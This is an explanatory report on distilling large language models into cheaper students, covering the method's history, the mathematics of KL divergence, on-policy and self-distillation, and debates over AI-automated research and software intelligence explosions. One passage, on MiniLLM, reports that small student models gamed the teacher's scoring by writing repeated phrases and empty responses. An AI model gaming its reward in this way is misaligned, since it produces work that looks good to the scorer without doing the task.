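# Distillation: how far frontier AI capability can be compressed into cheaper models

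## What distillation is and why the number of AI researchers depends on it

Distillation means training one artificial intelligence (AI) model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model to do much of what a large, expensive one does. It matters for AI research itself because AI companies now give part of their research work to copies of their own systems, and every running copy occupies chips. A company with a fixed stock of chips can run more of these automated researchers only if each copy uses less computing power, and distillation is one way to achieve that.

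### What a model is made of and what it costs to run

The models discussed here are language models, neural networks that take in text and continue it. A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. Weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and most writers use the two words interchangeably. A model's size is its number of parameters, which is hundreds of billions or more for large models. The network reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It produces its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the lengthened text becomes the input for the next step.

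Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run enormous quantities of text through the network and adjust its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field that governments commissioned. Post-training then refines the model for use. Developers may fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, or apply reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. One form of RL needs no teacher because the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether the answer to a mathematical problem is correct. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch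 now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A developer pays to train a model once, but pays for inference, which is running the finished model, every time it is used. As a rough rule, producing one token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token and a model with 14 billion needs about 28 billion. Memory use also grows in proportion to the number of weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the larger model takes up 140 gigabytes and the smaller one 28, and fetching the weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. Many recent large models use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network. The amount of arithmetic then depends on the size of that part, but the chips must still hold all the weights.

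Prices also fall with model size. In June 2026, OpenAI charged 30 dollars per million output tokens for the largest of its three GPT-5.6 models, 15 for the middle one and 6 for the smallest, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who logs AI releases. Prices include a margin and reflect competition, so they are only a loose guide to what the chips cost.

The number of tokens matters as much as the cost of each. Many current models work towards an answer in intermediate text called a reasoning trace, which can be far longer than the answer. A model can become cheaper to run by using less computation on each token or by needing fewer tokens for the same result.

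### Teachers, students and synthetic data

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer puts many questions to the teacher, throws out the poor answers, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a case from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to use the result of one expensive query many times. Economists would call this amortisation, because the developer pays for the teacher's computation once and spreads the cost over every later use of the student.

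Distillation can require little teacher output and little money. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which about 1,000 examples from leading models were enough to fine-tune a highly capable student. *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, a 2025 history of the method in Quanta Magazine, reports that the NovaSky laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, put the cost of training its reasoning model Sky-T1 at under 450 dollars, for results similar to those of a much larger open model. Such figures cover only the last stage of training. They exclude the cost of pretraining the model that NovaSky started from and the cost of the teacher.

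Text that a model writes for training is called synthetic data, which overlaps with distillation but is not the same thing. If a developer has a model write thousands of solutions, keeps the correct ones and trains the same model on them, the data are synthetic but there is no separate teacher. Conversely, a teacher can score each token of text that people wrote, and a student can train on those scores without any text written by the teacher.

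Writers disagree about what counts as distillation. Quanta Magazine uses the word narrowly, for methods that require access to the inside of the teacher, above all to the probabilities it computes. In this sense an outsider cannot distil a closed model, though the same article says a student can still learn a good deal from a closed model's answers to well-chosen questions. Bengio and colleagues and the Reuters reporters call that distillation too, and this broad sense is now the usual one. The owner of a teacher can use its probabilities, its reasoning traces and unlimited queries, while a competitor has only the text the owner sells. How well outsiders can copy a model is therefore a poor guide to how well its own developer can compress it.

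### Where the idea came from

Distillation is older than the language models developers now apply it to. In 2006 the best classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of separate models whose votes were combined. In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) pointed out that these ensembles were too large and slow for a search engine, a handheld computer or a hearing aid. To compress an ensemble, they ran unlabelled data through it, recorded its outputs, and trained a single small neural network to reproduce them. The small networks had about a thousand times fewer parameters and were often just as accurate.

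Nine years later, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) at Google gave the technique its present name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They credited Caruana's group with the strategy and added an explanation of why it works. A classifier that labels a photograph "BMW" also assigns small probabilities to the wrong answers, and the differences between these are informative. It gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times greater than it gives "carrot". A student trained on all of the teacher's probabilities, called soft targets, therefore learns which things resemble each other, which ordinary labels don't show.

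Hinton and colleagues first tested distillation on a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74 errors, which closes about nine-tenths of the gap. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the ordinary small network had none of the usual protections against memorising its training examples. A variant of the experiment gives stronger evidence. They removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. It did badly on 3s at first, but after they corrected a single number that set its overall tendency to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

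A second experiment is more relevant to running costs. The team trained ten copies of a speech recognition model and averaged their predictions, which raised the share of short audio frames classified correctly from 58.9% to 61.1%. A single model, the same size as each of the ten and trained on the averaged predictions, reached 60.8%. It kept more than 80% of the gain while using a tenth of the computation needed to run the ensemble. Its rate of wrong words, the measure that users notice, was 10.7%, the same as the ensemble's.

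According to Quanta Magazine, a conference rejected the 2015 paper, and interest in distillation grew only as models became larger and more expensive to run. Google's language model BERT, from 2018, was expensive to run, and within a year other developers had distilled it into a smaller model, DistilBERT, which businesses used widely. Google, OpenAI and Amazon now sell distillation as a service. The early experiments are limited evidence about present systems, however, because their student models chose among a fixed list of categories, in a single step, on inputs much like their training data. An automated researcher has to take thousands of steps, and an early mistake can spoil the rest.

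Developers have two other common ways of making a model cheaper. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, such as four instead of sixteen, which cuts the memory to a quarter but introduces small rounding errors. Pruning removes weights, or whole groups of units, that contribute little to the output. Both modify an existing network, whereas distillation trains a student that can differ from its teacher in size and design. Developers can combine all three methods.

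### Measuring how much a model can do

Researchers need a common scale to tell whether a cheap model has caught up with an expensive one. For the kind of work that automated researchers would do, a widely used scale is the time horizon, which comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people typically take. They timed human experts on software and research tasks, then ran the models on the same tasks. OpenAI's o3, then among the strongest, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

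METR's testers run each model six times on every task, record the successes, and fit a curve that estimates the probability of success from how long the task takes a human. Models fail more often at longer tasks, and the horizon is the task length at which the probability of success falls to 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter and is more relevant to work in which failures have serious consequences.

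METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts new measurements, explains how to interpret a time horizon. The two hours in a two-hour horizon is the time people need for the tasks, and models usually finish much faster. Two-hour tasks also vary in difficulty for a model, so it does not have an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks are well specified and can be scored automatically, and the human times are those of a competent newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, who lacks the background knowledge of a project's regular staff. Real research is messier, and METR found that models did worse on messier tasks.

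For distillation, the measure is mainly useful for estimating how far cheap models lag behind the best ones. If a cheap model this year has the horizon the best model had a year ago, it lags by a year on this measure. But in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the strongest models had by then reached that range. The measure can still compare a student with the leading models of earlier years, but it is of little help when the student and teacher are both above 16 hours.

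### From cheaper copies to more researchers

Suppose a large model can do a certain kind of research work, and its developer distils that ability into a student model that needs a fifth as much compute to run. The same chips can then run five times as many copies. If the student is still good enough at the work, the developer has five times as many AI researchers without buying hardware or waiting for a new data centre.

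Two recent OpenAI models give an idea of the size of the effect and of how much depends on that proviso. In *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* (September 2026), OpenAI priced the new model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of the prices of its flagship GPT-6 Astra, and claimed that it nearly matched Astra in coding, computer use and professional work. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, Sol equalled Astra on DeepSWE, a coding test, and came within 2.1 percentage points on a test of computer use at about a seventh of the cost per task. Astra still led on a test of scientific work, where Sol cost $5.47 per task against Astra's $23.80, or a little less than a quarter as much. So the saving depends on the task as well as on the price of a token. The scores and prices are OpenAI's own, and a similar score at a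 lower price does not prove that one model learned from the other.

Whether distillation multiplies researchers in practice depends on three questions. The first is how long a cheaper model takes to match the level that a frontier model, the most capable in existence at the time, has just reached. Until it does, the developer can get the newest abilities only by running the expensive model, and if the frontier moves quickly, the student may always be a copy of an outdated model. The second is whether a student must remain less capable than its teacher. If so, adding researchers this way lowers their quality, but if not, a developer could have the larger workforce with no loss. The third is how many automated researchers a fixed compute budget can support, which depends on the other two because a copy counts only if it can do the work. Five cheap copies may be worth more than one expensive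 copy for running many routine experiments, but less for finding an idea that none of the five would have had.

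## How a student model is trained on a teacher

Distillation methods differ in whether the developer takes a full set of probabilities from the teacher or only finished text, and in whether the teacher or the student writes the text used in training. These choices affect what the student learns, how much the training costs, and whether someone who does not own the teacher can use the method.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

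A language model gets its probabilities for the next token from raw scores, called logits, which a function called softmax converts so that they add up to one. For distillation, Hinton and colleagues first divided every logit by a number T, the temperature:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum is over all tokens j in the vocabulary. Models normally run at a temperature of 1, and a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. In an example from *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015), a temperature of 3 turns probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 into 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14.

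Suppose these are a teacher's probabilities for the token after "The capital of Australia is", in a vocabulary that contains only "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Tuesday". A student gives 0.95 to "Canberra" and 0.025 to each of the others. It has the right answer, but it has not learned that "Sydney" is a more sensible mistake than "Tuesday". The usual measure of the distance between the two models is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

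KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v)/Q(v))

P(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, Q(v) is the student's, and ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical, and training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce it. In the example the divergence is only about 0.01, so the student has little to learn from. Training pushes each of the student's logits up or down in proportion to the difference between the two models' probabilities, divided by T. For "Tuesday" the push is 0.025 − 0.01 = 0.015.

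Raising the temperature of both models to 3 makes the gap easier to see. The student's probabilities are then roughly 0.63, 0.19 and 0.19, compared with the teacher's 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. Hinton and colleagues also multiplied the loss, the quantity that training reduces, by the square of the temperature, because a higher temperature otherwise weakens the pushes by about that factor. With both changes, the push on "Tuesday" rises to 0.14, about nine times what it was. They combined this loss with a smaller one that rewards the correct answer, and ran the finished student at a temperature of 1.

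The best temperature depends on the student's size. In Hinton and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, students with at least 300 units in each of two layers did about equally well at any temperature above 8, but a student with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. At very high temperatures, the method amounts to copying the teacher's logits, including those of very unlikely answers, as Caruana's group had done. Hinton's group concluded that a student much too small to hold everything the teacher knows can benefit from ignoring the logits of very unlikely answers.

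For a language model, the software makes this comparison at every position in a text and averages the results. The vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen models has about 151,000 tokens, so a 1,000-token text involves about 151 million pairs of probabilities.

### Training on text that the teacher wrote

A developer can also train the student on the teacher's finished responses, without the teacher's probabilities. Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush introduced this method, sequence-level distillation, in 2016. *From Teacher to Student* (2025) gives its loss as −ln Q(ŷ), where ŷ is a response the teacher wrote and Q(ŷ) is the probability that the student would write exactly that response. Training therefore treats every token in the response as correct, and adjusts the student most where it gave the teacher's token a low probability.

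Kim and Rush used the response that a search procedure found to be most probable under the teacher. Developers can also sample responses at random according to the teacher's probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells a training service, points out in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) that sampling leads to the same objective as matching the probabilities. But each sampled response reveals less than the probabilities do. In the Canberra example, a developer would need about a hundred sampled responses to see "Sydney" four times and "Tuesday" once, whereas the teacher's probabilities show the difference immediately.

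Discarding a teacher's poor answers can remove a sizeable share of the training data. In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built a typical synthetic dataset for comparison with their own method. They had a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters write a reasoning trace and an answer for each of about 46,000 mathematical problems. They checked the answers against the known solutions with a program called Math-Verify and discarded the wrong ones, which left about 35,000 problems. Fine-tuning a Qwen2.5-Math model with 7 billion parameters on these traces raised its average score on six mathematics tests from 19.0% to 39.5%. The teacher scored 46.0% under the same limit on response length.

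Discarding teacher outputs with wrong final answers makes the training set more accurate than the teacher's unfiltered output, which is one reason a student might surpass its teacher. But this check examines only final answers, so a reasoning trace that reaches the right result through a faulty step stays in the training set. Many kinds of work have no such check. Thinking Machines Lab cites a 2023 finding that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy.

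The student also needs many examples to keep improving. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a larger model's responses to about 400,000 problems. The student reached 60% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. Its score rose quickly over the first 50,000 to 100,000 problems, then by a roughly constant amount each time the number of problems doubled. Extending that trend, the company estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million problems.

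### Why errors build up

A student trained only on the teacher's texts learns to continue text that the teacher wrote. When it runs on its own, it continues text that it wrote itself. One odd choice can produce text that the teacher would never have written, and that the student's training therefore never covered. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes how an early error can then lead to others.

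The number of bad tokens in a response grows faster with length if the student cannot recover from its errors. Suppose a student goes wrong once in every 10,000 tokens on average and writes responses of 1,000 tokens. If it always recovers at the next token, the average response contains 0.1 bad tokens. If it never recovers, every token after the first error is also bad, and the average is nearly 50. Doubling the response length doubles the average in the first case but roughly quadruples it in the second. Real models fall between these extremes because they can often correct their own mistakes. But the student has to learn to do this, and a strong teacher's texts contain few examples of the kinds of mistakes the student makes.

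The standard remedy comes from imitation learning, which trains programs to copy an expert. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the remedy to DAgger, a 2011 method. Researchers let the learner act, ask the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and train the learner on those answers.

### Letting the student write

On-policy distillation applies this remedy to language models. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a system's way of choosing actions, and training is on-policy when the student learns from its own choices. Training on the teacher's texts is off-policy. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab describes, each round has four steps:

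1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the response and computes, for each token, the probability that it would have chosen the same token at that point.
3. The software subtracts the logarithm of the teacher's probability from the logarithm of the student's. The result is the penalty for that token.
4. Training makes tokens with high penalties less likely.

If the student sampled a token to which both models assigned probability 0.5, the penalty is zero. If the teacher instead assigned it probability 0.01, the penalty is ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9. The procedure takes little compute because the small student generates the text, and the teacher can process a whole response in one pass.

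Thinking Machines Lab illustrates token-level penalties with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The right answer is that none are left, but the student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, treated the question as pure arithmetic. A teacher with 235 billion parameters heavily penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed naturally from the preceding text. A reward based only on the final result would have shown that the attempt failed, but not where it went wrong.

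Agarwal and colleagues developed generalised knowledge distillation, which trains a student on a mix of text it writes itself and text from a fixed dataset. A setting between 0 and 1 determines the student's share. They tested the method with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. Averaged over the students, training entirely on their own text improved them 2.1 times as much as the usual methods did in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic. The students had already gone through ordinary fine-tuning, because a teacher's corrections are of little use until the student can write passable text.

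In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that a student can exploit this kind of training. Their students, especially the small ones, sometimes wrote repeated phrases that got high scores from the teacher. The scoring also favoured short responses, so students would produce empty ones. The researchers fixed the repetition by mixing in the teacher's probabilities, at a weight of 20%, whenever the student chose a token during training. They fixed the empty responses by averaging the later part of the score over the length of the response.

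On-policy distillation became popular in 2025, when the Qwen3 team reported how little computation it needed. Their student, already trained on a teacher's texts, scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. According to the figures that Thinking Machines Lab reproduces from their report, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. Thinking Machines Lab then raised its own student's score from 60% to 70% with 77,000 problems, and estimated by extrapolation that this took 9 to 30 times less computation than off-policy training on 2 million problems. The test has only 30 problems, so a ten-point gap is three problems. The lab's student had already trained on 400,000 of a teacher's responses, so on-policy distillation followed off-policy distillation instead of replacing it.

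### Two directions of divergence

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Forward KL, KL(P‖Q), weights each answer by the teacher's probability for it, and reverse KL, KL(Q‖P), weights it by the student's. The choice between them matters mainly when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly, since a student that can match it can bring both to zero.

A teacher might solve a programming problem with a loop in 49% of its responses and with recursion (a function calling itself) in another 49%, while the remaining 2% are a broken mixture of the two. The student can't keep the two methods apart, so it can either learn one fairly well or learn an imprecise mix of both.

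| | Teacher | Student that learns one method | Student that blurs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Broken mixture | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Recursion | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Forward KL | | 1.58 | 0.42 |
| Reverse KL | | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Forward KL gives the blurred student the lower loss, even though 40% of its programs fail. The one-method student's loss is high because it almost never uses recursion, which the teacher uses about half the time. This alone adds 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.01), or 1.9. Reverse KL gives the one-method student the lower loss, because the blurred student often writes programs that the teacher almost never writes. This adds 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.02), or 1.2, to the blurred student's loss. Gu and colleagues illustrated the same effect by fitting a curve with one peak to a distribution with two. They chose reverse KL because, for a small model, a few kinds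 of correct answer are better than many kinds of unreliable ones.

The average penalty in on-policy distillation is an estimate of reverse KL, so the two are often used together, just as training on the teacher's texts is used with forward KL. But a developer can combine either direction with either source of text, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) attributes the recent preference for reverse KL to better results in practice. It also points out that reverse KL can be low even when the student has learned little about the less likely tokens.

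That loss of variety can do harm later if a developer follows distillation with reinforcement learning, which depends on the student trying different things. In an experiment in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), students learned from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and then went through reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the score of the student distilled with reverse KL fell from about 45% to about 36% on a set of 500 math problems, while the score of the student distilled with forward KL rose from about 40% to about 45%. The method that produces the best student immediately after distillation is therefore not always the best when more training follows.

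### When a stronger teacher does not help

A penalty shows that the student's token was a poor choice but does not identify a better one. Liu and colleagues found that training with such penalties breaks down when the student and teacher write very differently. A student with 1.5 billion parameters improved steadily under a 7-billion-parameter teacher from its own model family. Under a stronger teacher from another family, its scores fell sharply, and its responses grew longer without limit after only about 100 training steps.

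Their solution was to train the student, at every point in its own text, towards the teacher's most likely next token. This is on-policy training with forward KL, limited to a single token. They combined it with reinforcement learning and tested it on the 7-billion-parameter student described earlier, which averaged 45.6% on the six mathematics tests, against 25.7% for on-policy distillation with reverse KL. A good version of reinforcement learning without a teacher reached 43.4%, so the teacher added about two points.

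In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it on a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family with slightly higher scores. The student fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning. Using the student's own earlier version as the teacher had nearly the same effect. Li and colleagues conclude that the student copies the teacher's way of reasoning, whatever the teacher's score, and that distillation helps only if the teacher has learned something the student has not. They rescued some failing runs by first training the student on the teacher's texts. They also found that the teacher's corrections become less reliable later in a long response, which is a problem for the long tasks that automated researchers would do.

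### A model as its own teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but with extra information in its prompt. Suppose a coding model often fails to run a program's tests. The developer has the model attempt a task, then adds a hint to the prompt, such as a reminder to run the tests, and has the model recompute its probabilities for the text it wrote. The probabilities change where the hint is relevant. Training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint, until it behaves as if the hint were always there. The extra information can also be a worked solution or feedback from a program that failed.

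The method can make a model cheaper to run without making it smaller, because the model no longer needs to process the hint each time. Similarly, a developer can train a model to complete tasks without the long reasoning trace it previously needed.

The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of the company's internal documents and ordinary chat. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The company then trained the fine-tuned model by on-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher and prompts unrelated to the documents. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the score on the documents rose to 41%.

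### What access each method needs

Gu and colleagues distinguish black-box distillation, which uses only text the teacher generates, from white-box distillation, which also uses the teacher's probabilities or internal calculations. A model's owner can use white-box methods, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes its parameters. If the model is closed, outsiders can generally use only black-box methods.

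| Method | What the developer needs | Possible with someone else's closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the teacher's answers | Finished text | Yes |
| Training on reasoning traces | The full intermediate text | Only if the owner shows it |
| Matching probabilities on a fixed text | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary, or the likeliest part of it | Generally not |
| On-policy distillation with penalties | The teacher's probability for each token the student wrote | Generally not |
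| On-policy distillation with the teacher's top choice | The teacher's next token after every part of the student's text | Only if the service can continue supplied text, at about one query per token |
| Self-distillation | The model's own probabilities, and the means to train it | No |

Token-by-token methods work best when the teacher and student split text into tokens the same way. Di and colleagues cite evidence that a mismatch can cause good text to be penalized.

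*Stepwise-Querying* (2026) describes how outsiders can distil some of a closed model's reasoning without access to its reasoning trace. The developer asks the teacher for a brief solution, then for expansions of it, and trains the student on these responses. The experiments used DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 as teachers and treated them as if they were closed.

### What the developers of 2026 models report

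Companies still commonly compress a large model into a smaller one, according to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The article collects what several companies disclose. According to Google's technical report, the final training of Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models, relied on distillation from a large teacher. Hugging Face infers from a similar description that Gemma 4 was trained this way too. Qwen3, from 2025, used a large teacher to train small students on text the students wrote themselves.

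A newer use of distillation, which has become more common this year, is to combine experts in different subjects into one student. Developers train the experts separately because reinforcement learning in one subject tends to weaken what a model learned in another. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its own model, describes on-policy distillation with reverse KL from more than ten such teachers. According to Hugging Face, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also had more than ten teachers, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash used the same approach. GLM-5, another Chinese model, was distilled from an earlier version of itself to recover abilities it had lost during later training. Cursor, which makes a coding program, trained its Composer 2.5 model by self-distillation with hints.

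Many developers estimate the divergence between teacher and student using only the token that the student chose, which takes little compute but is noisy. DeepSeek reports that it found these estimates unstable, so it compared probabilities over the full vocabulary. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists the engineering that made this practical, such as loading each teacher into memory only when needed and storing the output of its last layer, from which the software can rebuild the probabilities.

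With several teachers, the direction of the divergence also determines how the student combines them. Di and colleagues prove that forward KL leads to a weighted average of the teachers' probabilities, while reverse KL leads to a geometric mean, the root of their product. Suppose there are two possible answers, and an expert teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 while an uninformed teacher gives it 0.5. The average is 0.70 and the geometric mean, once rescaled, is 0.75, so reverse KL keeps more of the expert's confidence. But if the second teacher is wrong and gives the correct answer only 0.001, the average is still 0.45, while the rescaled geometric mean falls to about 0.09. One badly mistaken teacher can therefore do much more damage under reverse KL, which DeepSeek uses.

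Hugging Face notes that the teachers in these mergers are usually the same size as the student. Merging experts therefore improves a model without making it cheaper to run, and a developer's statement that it uses distillation is not evidence that it has compressed a model. The article's examples come mostly from developers that publish their models' parameters. None come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the article doesn't show how those companies make their cheaper models.

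## Three views of how far capability can be compressed

People disagree widely about how much of a large model's ability a cheap one can keep, and what developers disclose about their methods does not settle the question. Some think that compression is fast and loses little, so a company can soon run many times more automated researchers on the same chips. Others compare the cheaper model to a water-skier behind a boat, who can keep up with the boat but never pass it. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, has described a process in which an expensive system produces training data for a cheaper one, which becomes the starting point for the next expensive system.

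Few of these arguments are about distillation alone. The case for fast compression comes mostly from work on software progress in general, and the water-skier analogy comes from an article about competition between American and Chinese companies.

### Fast compression

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in March by the non-profit research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if the stock of chips stopped growing once AI systems could do every task in AI research. By software they mean everything except the chips, including network design, training methods, data and the tools around the model. Better software can let a model do something new or do the same thing with less computing power. Eth and Davidson list distillation among the techniques that specifically make models more efficient to run. They estimate,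 with substantial uncertainty, that the efficiency of running language models doubles about every six months. At that rate, the same chips could run four times as many copies of an equally able system after a year.

If those copies do AI research, they find the next improvement sooner because there are more of them. Lower running costs matter most at the start, because the first systems able to do the whole job may be very expensive. Eth and Davidson suggest that such a system might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, so that even ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

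Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. They assume that the workforce consists of separate AI systems, each able to do every research task. All progress takes the form of equally valuable papers, which every system writes at the same rate. They also assume that the systems never become more productive, only cheaper to run. The model therefore represents perfect compression, since the only change is in how many equally good researchers fit on the chips.

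Suppose one system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four systems need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, even though the number of systems keeps growing. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two systems finish in a month and a half, and if the number of papers needed keeps growing at that slower rate, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

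More generally, suppose that each doubling takes k times as many papers as the previous one. After n doublings there are 2ⁿ systems, and the next doubling takes 2 × kⁿ papers, so its length in months is

2 × kⁿ / 2ⁿ = 2 × (k/2)ⁿ

| | k = 3 | k = 2 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers for the first three doublings | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Months for the first three doublings | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |
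| Systems running after eight months | 4 | 16 | no limit |

The tipping point is k = 2, where the number of papers needed grows exactly as fast as the workforce. When k is 1.5, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months. An infinite workforce is impossible, so some limit that the toy model leaves out would have to slow the doublings before then.

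For real research, Eth and Davidson use a quantity r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. A more capable model also counts as a doubling if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies would. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and at r = 3 it takes 63% as long. They argue from past trends that r is probably above 1, and add that even slowing progress can be fast for a while. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

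Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, reached a more moderate conclusion five months later. Their median value for r is 1.2, which means each doubling takes about 89% as long as the last, or 94% if duplicated effort among researchers working in parallel halves the exponent. They also assume that software has a ceiling, somewhere between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the level of the first systems to automate AI research fully, and they lower r towards zero as software approaches it. They estimate a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years of progress would. They describe the calculation as back-of-the-envelope.

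Neither paper estimates how much of the gain would come from distillation. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they extrapolate broad trends and do not model how AI systems would improve software, whether by writing synthetic data or by inventing algorithms. Transformer's article *When AI starts writing itself*, which draws on an interview with Davidson, makes the link to compression more explicit. It lists "compressing models without major performance loss" among the ways a capable AI might get around a shortage of chips, along with better training curricula and more efficient experiments.

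In the same article, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, which creates training data for automating software engineering, objects that automating research effort would not by itself produce enormous progress, because testing ideas and training new models also take computing power. Davidson agreed that limited computing power was the strongest objection to his scenario. Davidson and Houlden account for it by calculating research input as research labour raised to the power α, multiplied by computing power for experiments raised to the power 1 − α. If α were 0.5, four times as many researchers with the same chips for experiments would double the research input. In this formula extra researchers always help, though by less and less. If experiments are a fixed requirement that better planning cannot reduce, the formula overstates how much extra researchers help.

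Another argument for fast compression is based on how quickly developers can reproduce an ability after someone else has reached it. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, calls this catch-up progress. The team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls about 20-fold each year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

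Catch-up could be faster than progress at the frontier for two reasons. Once a model has an ability, it can write good training data for smaller models. Other developers also learn that the ability is achievable, and may learn the methods behind it. Some researchers leave distilled models out of estimates of catch-up progress, arguing that part of their cost is the cost of the teacher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* rejects this as unprincipled, because developers will by default use existing models to train later ones.

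This argument supports a large automated workforce only indirectly, because the estimate is for training, while the number of copies depends on the cost of running them. In MIRI's comparison of two Qwen models, the newer one took about a tenth as much computing power to train and got better results, but it cost more to use because its answers took many more tokens. MIRI also cautions that catching up differs from advancing the frontier. A company might reproduce last year's best model very cheaply and still have no quick way to make a better one.

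### The student in the teacher's wake

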